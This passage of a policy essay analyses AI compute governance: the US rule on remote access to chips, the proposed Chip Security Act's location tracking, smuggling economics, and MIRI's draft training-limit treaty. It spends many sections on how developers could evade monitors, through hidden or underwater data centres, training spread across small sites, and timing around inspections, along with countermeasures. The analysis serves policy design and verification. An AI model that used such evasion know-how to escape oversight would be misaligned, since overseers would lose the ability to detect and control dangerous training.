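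To stop companies from splitting their computing among several sites, the rule adds together data centres that are connected to share work. Unconnected sites count separately, so a customer might still use a form of structuring by renting less than the threshold at each of several sites. This would be much less useful for training one large AI model, because the sites would have to work together and would then probably count as connected.

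A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence if it exceeds the threshold. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts to show users. Since the same chips can train other AI models, BIS may need to know how customers use the chips as well as who the customers are.

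Chip suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before sending the chips. This makes it riskier for a Chinese company to rent through a front company, although a well-disguised owner could still pass the check.

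The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. Malaysia has announced its own checks. Its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

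The legal basis remains disputed. BIS now says supplying chips for this kind of rental has required a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable," and WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it may have lacked that authority. The rule is already in force, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

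Restricting rentals could push some Chinese companies towards smuggling. National Law Review suggests that companies had little reason to smuggle chips into China when they could apparently rent the same chips legally nearby. A company that loses this option may use Chinese chips, apply for a licence, give up some of its work or buy smuggled chips. If many choose smuggling, American officials would lose track of the chips as well as control over them, because they can ask a data centre in Malaysia for its records but can't inspect a smuggled chip in China.

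The new licences for Southeast Asia could instead reduce both smuggling and remote access, because they make it harder to obtain chips to smuggle. The rule is too recent for anyone to know which effect is larger.

### Tracking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make missing chips easier to detect by having the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

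Commerce could choose from methods including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips themselves. One such signal is the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network delay could also cause it.

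In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

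Nvidia's later actions are better evidence on whether chips can be tracked. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. This strongly suggests that tracking is possible, at least for customers who cooperate. It doesn't show that the software would work against a smuggler who removes it or disconnects the chips, though a chip that stops reporting would give inspectors a reason to visit.

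Nvidia has also objected to putting remote "kill switches" and back doors in its chips, which it says hackers could exploit. This is a reasonable concern about a system that can shut down a chip, but a system that only reports a location is less dangerous. The version of the bill the committee approved required neither remote shutdown nor location tracking in the chip, according to ZDNet Korea, and it let companies count some existing security practices towards compliance.

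That flexibility could also weaken the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the results of Chile's fish inspections support the concern.

Location checks also can't detect remote use. A check on a chip in Malaysia gives the same result whether the customer using it is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule therefore address different ways around the export controls, and enforcing only one would leave buyers with a reason to use the route the other covers.

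Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would get information from people instead of chips. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Large smuggling networks may be vulnerable to this because they need brokers, warehouse staff and accountants, each of whom could earn more by informing.

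### Whether legal H200 sales reduced smuggling

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a 25% fee going to the US government. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than the B200. On 15 January 2026, BIS put the policy into effect by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

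Under the concealment model, legal sales should reduce smuggling, because a buyer who can get a suitable chip legally has less to gain from a smuggled one but must go to the same lengths to hide it. The government's main stated reason for the policy was different. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem."

An earlier episode involving the H20 fits the prediction, but it was too brief and poorly measured to be a strong test. When the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, according to Epoch. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch doesn't know whether smuggling recovered.

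There is even less evidence on the H200. Epoch's estimate ends in December 2025, before BIS issued the new rule, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026.

Even with data on smuggling in 2026, it would be difficult to isolate the effect of legal sales. The Super Micro charges came two months after the rule and may have disrupted a large smuggling network. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad for most of the year, which would also have reduced the demand for smuggled ones.

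The legal supply was also limited. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a chip to China at half the amount sent to customers in the United States, and required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. By late 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. If smuggling didn't fall, the reason could be that too few legal chips were available, rather than that buyers preferred smuggled ones.

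Finally, an H200 may be a poor substitute for what smugglers sell. The Financial Times found that the B200, which remained banned, was the most sought-after chip on the illegal market in mid-2025. Suppose an H200 costs 100 and a B200 costs 150. A legal H200 would cost 125 if the 25% fee were passed on to the buyer. Epoch says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggled B200 would cost 225 to 300. But a B200 does the work of 2.5 H200s, so the computing power of one H200 would cost only 90 to 120. A buyer who cared only about the price of computing power would still choose the smuggled chip.

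Prices could be a better test than the number of smugglers caught. If legal sales met much of the demand, the price of smuggled H200s should have fallen towards the legal price, while the price of smuggled B200s should have fallen less. Arrests and stricter checks on exporters would instead tend to raise both prices by making chips harder to get.

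## Whether limits on AI training would lead to hidden data centres

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced AI chips. Some researchers want governments to go further and limit how much anyone can train an AI model, wherever the chips are. One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI wants to prevent companies and states from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. It thinks superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction.

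### The proposed limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations. More operations generally produce a more capable model, so the treaty allows or prohibits training runs based on how many they use.

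| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ban would apply to models smaller than some that companies have already trained, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

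Because inspectors can't count operations from outside a building, the treaty also controls chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running constantly at their rated speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs are slower. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors continuous physical access to the monitored sites. It could also send inspectors to suspicious sites at short notice.

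The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better methods reduce the computing power a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third every year. At that rate, in three years 16 H100s could do what takes 432 today. To keep the same control, the coalition would by then have to lower its limit to less than one H100, and the rules could cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

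### The objection in four premises

Critics argue that such limits would drive AI development underground. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, includes this among several ways a pause could increase the risk of catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. Some developers would still want to train large models after a ban.
2. They could do so in secret.
3. Monitors could not adapt well enough to find them.
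4. Hidden development would be more dangerous than the open development it replaced.

The first three support the weaker claim that the remaining development would be harder to find. The stronger claim, that the ban would increase total harm, also depends on the fourth. No government has tried a ban like this, so the evidence comes from engineering estimates, simulations and comparisons with other controlled goods.

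### Who would still want to train large models

Demand for prohibited AI training would probably continue after a ban, mainly among governments. Belrose argues that any country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign a ban, or by signing and continuing to train in secret. Some supporters of limits share this concern. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects strong incentives to build dangerous models because those models would also be highly capable, and warns that states might stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

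Companies would have less to gain from training models in secret. They train large models mostly to sell access to them, and a secret model is hard to advertise or show to investors. A company could still use a secret model in its own work, but it could also keep selling its existing models legally.

A government could run a hidden data centre without customers. Scher and colleagues respond that leaders who understood the danger would support a halt. Most might, but a single government could still start a secret programme if it thought the danger was exaggerated or trusted itself to control the AI it built.

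Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would cover only some countries, so much of the predicted effect is displacement to the others. Investment and the least cautious researchers would move there, and some developers would stay at home but use computers abroad. When tax treaties covered only some havens, offshore depositors similarly moved their money to the others.

Scher and colleagues agree that a partial ban would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the ban has to be global, while Belrose thinks a global ban is very unlikely. The rest of the objection matters most if nearly every country signs, because developers would then have few countries to move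 to and more reason to hide.

### How visible data centres are

Training the largest models takes a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so a large site also needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors making 20 visits a week could see 1,000 large sites in a year, but would need 19 years to see 20,000 smaller ones.

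The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is weak. It comes from a test of one program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. But a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

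But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe the effect of deliberate concealment as very uncertain.

Sales and ownership records can reveal chips that satellites miss. According to Epoch AI data used by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

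That million is a rough upper limit on hidden compute, meaning AI chips that operate without the monitor's knowledge. Many of the untraced chips may be in ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, partly because it had looked only for very large sites. Inspectors could at least ask a known owner where the rest were.

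*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes further ways to find undeclared sites. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a secret project. News reports and social media posts could reveal its construction, and inspectors could check declared sites for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues admit that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site whose operators kept strict secrecy.

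### How soon a hidden site could break the limit

A low limit on training is harder to verify than a high one, because a small site can exceed it quickly. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three different limits if its chips ran at half their rated speed. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit. California's AI safety law applies to training above 10²⁶ operations but doesn't ban it. Two other proposals for an international ban set the limit at 10²⁷.

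| Size of site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 6 years | 64 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months |

Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100s, which could exceed the treaty's lowest training limit in less than a month. The second premise is therefore true of the treaty as written. Whether this matters depends on how much training a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows.

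Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a safety margin, so that monitors could miss some violations without missing a dangerous one. A hidden training run slightly above the limit of 10²⁴ operations would use less computing power than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, which did not cause a catastrophe. The margin would shrink as training methods improved, because developers could get a much more capable model from the same number of operations.

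### Data centres under the sea

Underwater data centres show how expensive concealment can be. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could secretly train a leading model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that the state could probably supply the power and cooling, but that repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would add heavy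 costs and delays.

An underwater site would be hard to detect once it was running, because the sea disperses its heat and other coastal equipment makes similar sounds. Construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Repair visits would also create regular traffic at sea.

Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could build a hidden data centre at sea, and that a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. This is a good reason to worry less about sites at sea, but the more likely alternatives are also easier to build and maintain.

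### Training across many small sites

A developer might also train without a large site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit by linking many sites that are each too small to require registration. Rahman, who works at MIRI, reached this conclusion despite wanting compute limits to succeed.

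The finding depends on a simulation that extrapolates far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published training run of the main type that Rahman studied used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the proposed limit. Most of the simulation's efficiency estimates come from even smaller experiments, but Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies training together. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and never has to wait for a slow or broken machine.

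Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations, where distributed training could work better or worse than predicted. The conclusion is most convincing for the lowest limit, which is only about twice the size of a run developers have already completed.

Rahman also assessed six possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

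| Countermeasure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

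Rahman recommends the first four. Under a memory limit, any cluster that can hold more data than 16 H100s would have to be registered, even if it calculates more slowly. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. The treaty's definition of a cluster now includes such a limit.

Spreading a project across many sites also makes it more vulnerable to informants, because more people have to buy, install and repair the equipment. Each site that inspectors find can provide evidence about the others. Rahman compares the many small purchases to structuring in banking, since investigators can add them up. Investigators might therefore find evidence of the project in a company's accounts even if satellites can't detect it.

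These measures work less well against states, which can hide spending in a military budget and punish informants severely. This is a serious problem for the treaty because states are the most likely to want a hidden programme. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. As with nuclear inspections, other countries couldn't tell whether a government that refused was hiding a prohibited project or protecting ordinary military secrets.

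### Why a hidden run might last for years

A ban would change how long it makes sense to train a single model. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start allows more time for training, while a late start allows the use of better chips, better methods and a larger budget. If these advantages together grow at a continuous rate *g* per year, the value of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to

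*T* · *e*^(−*gT*)

This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Any longer run would fall behind one that started later with better resources.

Rahman uses this model, which Epoch AI developed, to compare the present with a world under the treaty. At present, chip performance for the same money grows about 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods threefold and spending 3.5-fold. These multiply to 14-fold growth a year, which limits the useful length of a training run to about four and a half months. For a world with strict limits, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% in chip performance, 50% in the efficiency of methods and 3% in spending. Combined growth is then 1.6-fold a year, and the maximum useful length rises to about two years.

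When legal AI development slows, a hidden developer has more time to make up for having fewer chips, but informants, auditors and inspectors also have more time to discover the project. If the chance of discovery were 3% a month, they would find 13% of projects lasting four and a half months and 52% of those lasting two years.

A shorter run isn't necessarily safer for the evader, because finishing the same amount of training sooner takes more chips, sites and staff. If the monthly risk rose in proportion to the number of sites, a project with five times as many sites that finished in a fifth of the time would face about the same total risk. A longer run is riskier only if some of the risk doesn't depend on the project's size, for instance because any of the few senior people who know the whole plan could inform at any time. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable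 models, would still choose long runs.

Hidden research could be a bigger problem than hidden chips. A small team working on better training methods doesn't need a distinctive building, and its discoveries would reduce the number of chips a later project had to hide. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so monitors could interview them and notice if prominent researchers disappeared from public work. But as Barnett points out, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. The third premise is therefore likely to become truer over time unless the research restrictions work.

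### Whether hidden development would be more dangerous

Belrose expects illegal laboratories to care much less about safety than legal ones. This is plausible because a secret project can't invite outside experts to test its model or learn from problems that the public finds. An employee who notices a danger can't easily report it without exposing the project. Fear of discovery could also lead the developers to rush.

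A ban could also leave law-abiding researchers less prepared. Belrose argues that researchers learn to make AI systems behave as intended when they test their ideas on powerful models and correct what goes wrong. Researchers limited to weaker models might know too little to help if a hidden developer produced a much stronger one.

Scher and colleagues argue that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence with minimal public oversight. If they are right, moving the work into hidden data centres would reduce scrutiny less than Belrose suggests.

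Hidden projects would also be fewer, smaller and slower. They would have trouble buying new chips, hiring openly and using other people's published advances. Rahman estimates that training across many sites linked by ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. A wealthy state could pay this, but many companies would not.

The effect of a ban on total risk depends on how many projects go into hiding and how much more dangerous they become. Suppose ten open projects each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. If a ban leaves only one hidden project that is five times as dangerous, the total risk falls to 10%. If it leaves three such projects, the risk rises to 27%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but the example shows that evidence that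 a hidden laboratory would be less careful is not enough to establish the fourth premise.

Delay could reduce the risk further by giving researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI, which is the main purpose of the treaty. But it could also mean that anyone who broke the treaty later would have better chips. Belrose notes that if chip performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it will rise 16-fold in a decade. This is a strong objection to a pause that covers only software. But if a strict treaty slowed the improvement to 6% a year, as Rahman assumes, chips would be only 1.8 times as good after ten years.

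A successful hidden training run might also be impossible to undo. Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Monitors therefore have to find a dangerous project before it finishes. If they find the data centre a month too late, they may have lost control of the model for good, whereas police who miss a shipment of cocaine can still catch the next one. A laboratory working openly could create the same problem without a ban, so this is mainly a reason for monitors to act early.

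### Whether to rely on controlling chips

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology," object to nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. They call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather make society more resilient by spreading defences across it, so that one failure does not defeat them all. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

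The treaty includes informants and research restrictions as well as chip controls, so it has more than one way to catch a violator. But it would be much harder to enforce if developers found a way to train dangerous models with very few chips. Scher and colleagues respond that defences can fail too. AI might help someone make a biological weapon that is much easier to use than to defend against, or attack computer systems before their owners can secure them. Governments could both restrict training and build resilience, which would be especially valuable if a hidden project succeeded.

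Barnett argues that governments should start tracking chips now, even if they never restrict training. Tracking is easier while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but neither condition is guaranteed to last. Smuggled chips are already harder to find, as they often lack formal records. Barnett stresses that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, so it can grow even while most chips remain easy to find.

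This is a good argument for early tracking, because tracking costs much less than a ban and could make a later one enforceable. But a government that sees tracking as the first step towards a ban has a reason to hide some of its chips before the system is complete.

Belrose also fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that people raised similar objections to controls on nuclear weapons, yet those controls mostly contained the weapons without creating a world dictatorship. The nuclear record suggests that controls can slow the spread of a dangerous technology but may not stop it completely, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say that even one such failure would be too many for their treaty.

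### Drugs, software and fissile material

Like illegal drugs, AI chips are small, valuable and easy to resell through intermediaries, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to report the deal. But very few companies can make advanced chips, while many people can produce drugs, so controlling a chip factory reduces supply in a way that arresting a drug trafficker usually doesn't. Chips also need electricity, cooling and maintenance wherever they end up.

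Police may have fewer chances to intercept AI chips than drugs. Drug users need constant new supplies, but a chip can work for years, so an evader who has already collected enough of them may not need another delivery. The treaty would therefore have to find existing chips as well as control new ones.

A trained model, like other software, can be copied over the internet at almost no cost, but the chips used to train it cannot. Knowledge of better training methods also spreads easily. Barnett therefore wants governments to intervene before training, when the developer still needs thousands of chips that inspectors can find and count.

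Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in nuclear weapons, is the closest of the three comparisons to AI chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that both are essential inputs that few actors control. The United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. A monitor can therefore watch a few producers instead of every possible user.

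Inspectors would find it harder to tell permitted use from prohibited use in AI than in nuclear technology. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains, civil and military nuclear programmes differ sharply in ways that AI projects don't. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and power reactors generally need far less enrichment than bombs. The same AI chip can switch from recommending videos to helping train a prohibited model without any physical change that an inspector could measure. Inspectors therefore also have to know what each cluster is calculating.

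## Designing enforcement that keeps an activity in view

The crackdown in the worked example made open acts riskier but left hiding as safe as before. Six hundred of the thousand people kept acting, all of them in hiding, and the monitor caught 30. To keep more of the activity in view, the monitor can make hiding riskier or offer people a lawful way to act that is less burdensome than hiding.

### Better detection or a licence

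Suppose the monitor catches 20% of hidden acts instead of 5%. With a penalty of 200, the expected penalty for a hidden act rises to 40. Hiding still costs 30, so the total is 70, compared with 80 for an open act. The 300 people whose gain exceeds 70 act in hiding, and the monitor catches 60 of them.

Suppose the monitor still catches only 5% of hidden acts but introduces a licence. People who apply may act under supervision, and the fees, paperwork and inspections cost them 25 per act. Hiding costs 40, so the 750 people whose gain exceeds 25 all apply, and nobody hides.

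| Policy | People who act | How they act | Acts the monitor knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackdown on open acts | 600 | hidden | 30 |
| Crackdown with better detection of hidden acts | 300 | hidden | 60 |
| Crackdown with a licence costing 25 | 750 | licensed | 750 |
| Better detection and a licence costing 65 | 350 | licensed | 350 |

The licence costing 25 allows more of the activity than any other policy in the table, but the monitor sees all of it. That is an improvement only if supervision reduces the harm enough. If each hidden act does 10 units of harm, 300 of them do 3,000, so the 750 licensed acts do less harm in total only if each does less than 4. A licence therefore suits activities that a government can tolerate under conditions, such as large cash deposits, which banks accept and report, but not activities like building a nuclear weapon.

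A licence also has to cost less than hiding, or people will go back to hiding. Better detection therefore lets the monitor set stricter conditions. While hiding costs 40, the conditions can't cost more than 40. Once better detection raises the cost of hiding to 70, the monitor can impose conditions that cost 65, and only 350 people then act, all of them in view.

MIRI's draft treaty on AI combines the two approaches, with a licence for medium-sized training runs and a ban on larger ones.

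### Unpredictable inspection

People who hold a licence may still break its conditions, so inspectors have to visit them. Suppose a licence holder gains 40 in any week when it breaks the conditions, but pays a fine of 200 if an inspector visits that week. The inspectorate can make 13 visits a year. If it visits every fourth week, the licence holder breaks the conditions in the other 39 weeks and the inspectors find nothing. If it instead visits with a 25% chance each week, it still averages 13 visits a year, but a violation now carries an expected fine of 50, so the licence holder complies all year. Results from the trials in Chile and Rajasthan also support unpredictable enforcement.

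Game theorists call this an inspection game, because the inspectors have incentives too. Suppose a visit costs the inspectorate 10 and catching a violation is worth 100 to it. A visit is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 10%. When everyone complies, visits look like a waste of money, but if the inspectors stop visiting, licence holders start breaking the conditions again.

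In the stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. Inspectors visit in 20% of weeks, so the expected fine equals the gain from a violation. The licence holder breaks the conditions in 10% of weeks, just often enough to make a visit worth its cost. If the fine doubles to 400, inspectors need to visit in only 10% of weeks, which saves inspection costs, but the licence holder still breaks the conditions in 10% of weeks.

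The inspectorate does better if it can commit to a 25% chance of a visit whatever it finds, because a violation is then never worth the risk. This requires a budget that doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectors catch. If a legislature cut the budget because inspectors were finding few violations, the violations would return.

Rehman argues that inspections of AI chips must be random or almost unannounced, because operators could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. A day's notice may matter little if inspectors only want to count chips, since moving thousands of servers takes time. It matters much more if they want to know what the chips are calculating, because an operator can stop a program in moments. However, random visits disrupt lawful businesses, and inspectors need a legal right to enter at short notice.

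### Control at production chokepoints

Inspectors can visit only the places they know about, but controls on production can also affect evaders who never apply for a licence, provided they need something that only a few companies make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls at three chokepoints for AI: the factories that make the chips, the companies that distribute them and the services that give users access to them. The proposals include production quotas and a global chip registry. The paper compares early controls to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages.

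Governments can also intervene further up the supply chain. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed to attach measures to the annual defence bill, including tighter limits on selling China chipmaking machines.

Chokepoints also have drawbacks. Lawful buyers face the delays and paperwork too, and whoever controls the supply gains power over everyone who needs it. A country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to build its own factories, which foreign monitors may not be able to inspect.

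Tracking chips from the factory would help inspectors find them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow, while many small sites could train a model together. Inspectors could start without new technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Remote location checks need more secure chips, because an evader who extracted a chip's digital key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

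*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, suggests following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction rather than counting every chip, perhaps with an exemption for small owners. If a company has bought 100,000 chips and secretly diverted 1,000 of them, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. But inspectors have to draw the sample from the factory's records, because the company could leave the missing chips off its own list. Chips sold before tracking began are therefore harder to check.

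No global registry of this kind exists, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act are still only proposed. The version a House committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the checks. It also let the department waive some of the rules if they might harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea.

### Random audits

Random audits can also show how much ordinary enforcement misses. Inspectors usually go where they suspect a violation, so they learn little about everyone else. In a random audit, they examine some people or sites regardless of suspicion, and much more thoroughly than usual.

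Suppose a country has 10,000 licensed sites, and ordinary enforcement catches 50 violators a year. Auditors then examine 400 sites at random and find violations at 12 of them, or 3%. This suggests that about 300 sites nationwide are breaking the rules and that ordinary enforcement catches about 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the true number of violators could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 520, and the detection rate from about 10% to 30%. Even this range is more informative than the number of cases alone. If the monitor repeats the audit after a crackdown, it can see whether violations have fallen or inspectors are missing more of them.

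Random inspections would greatly improve estimates of chip smuggling, for which Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate of around 25%. If inspectors tried to find 1,000 exported chips chosen at random and could not locate 20, they could estimate that 2% of all exported chips were missing. Some of the missing chips might be broken or badly recorded, so inspectors would still have to find out how many had been smuggled.

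Most of the people auditors examine will have done nothing wrong, and the audits take staff away from more promising cases. Audits also miss violations that are too well hidden, and they can't cover secret sites that aren't on any list.

### Amnesty for declaration

People already hiding may want to switch to a licence but fear punishment for past violations. In the worked example, switching saves 15 per act. If declaring leads to a penalty of 200 for past acts, a person needs 14 more acts to recover it, and many will therefore stay hidden. An amnesty removes the penalty, which makes switching worthwhile immediately. It also gives the monitor information about activity it might never have found.

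If people come to expect another amnesty, they may break the rules now and plan to declare later, and those who complied from the start may feel cheated. Tax authorities have reduced this problem by requiring people who declare hidden offshore accounts to pay the unpaid tax and a reduced penalty. A strict deadline also helps, especially if the monitor will soon get better at finding those who stay hidden.

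A compute regime could use an amnesty to bring existing chips into a registry. Owners would declare their chips by a set date and face penalties only for chips that inspectors found later. The grace period in the American rule on remote access is a limited version of this. A government that wanted a secret programme wouldn't declare its chips, but an amnesty could shorten the list of unexplained chips that inspectors have to investigate.

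### Independent evidence and protected informants

A monitor can make hiding harder by combining several sources of evidence. If three independent sources each miss half of all violations, together they miss only an eighth. But the sources have to fail for different reasons. Two satellites don't provide independent evidence about a site in a tunnel if neither can detect activity inside it.

More sources also produce more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules, and each of the three sources wrongly flags 5% of the sites that comply. Together they flag about nine of the ten violators, but also about 140 compliant sites. A flag should therefore lead to questions, not an immediate penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain.

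Informants can reveal things that equipment can't measure, such as a project's purpose. They also make large conspiracies riskier. If each person who knew a secret had an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year, a secret shared by ten people would have about a 10% chance of coming out within a year. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and a secret shared by that many people would have a 94% chance. But real projects can limit who knows the full plan, and people who fear punishment may keep quiet. The number of people needed could also fall as AI takes over more of the work.

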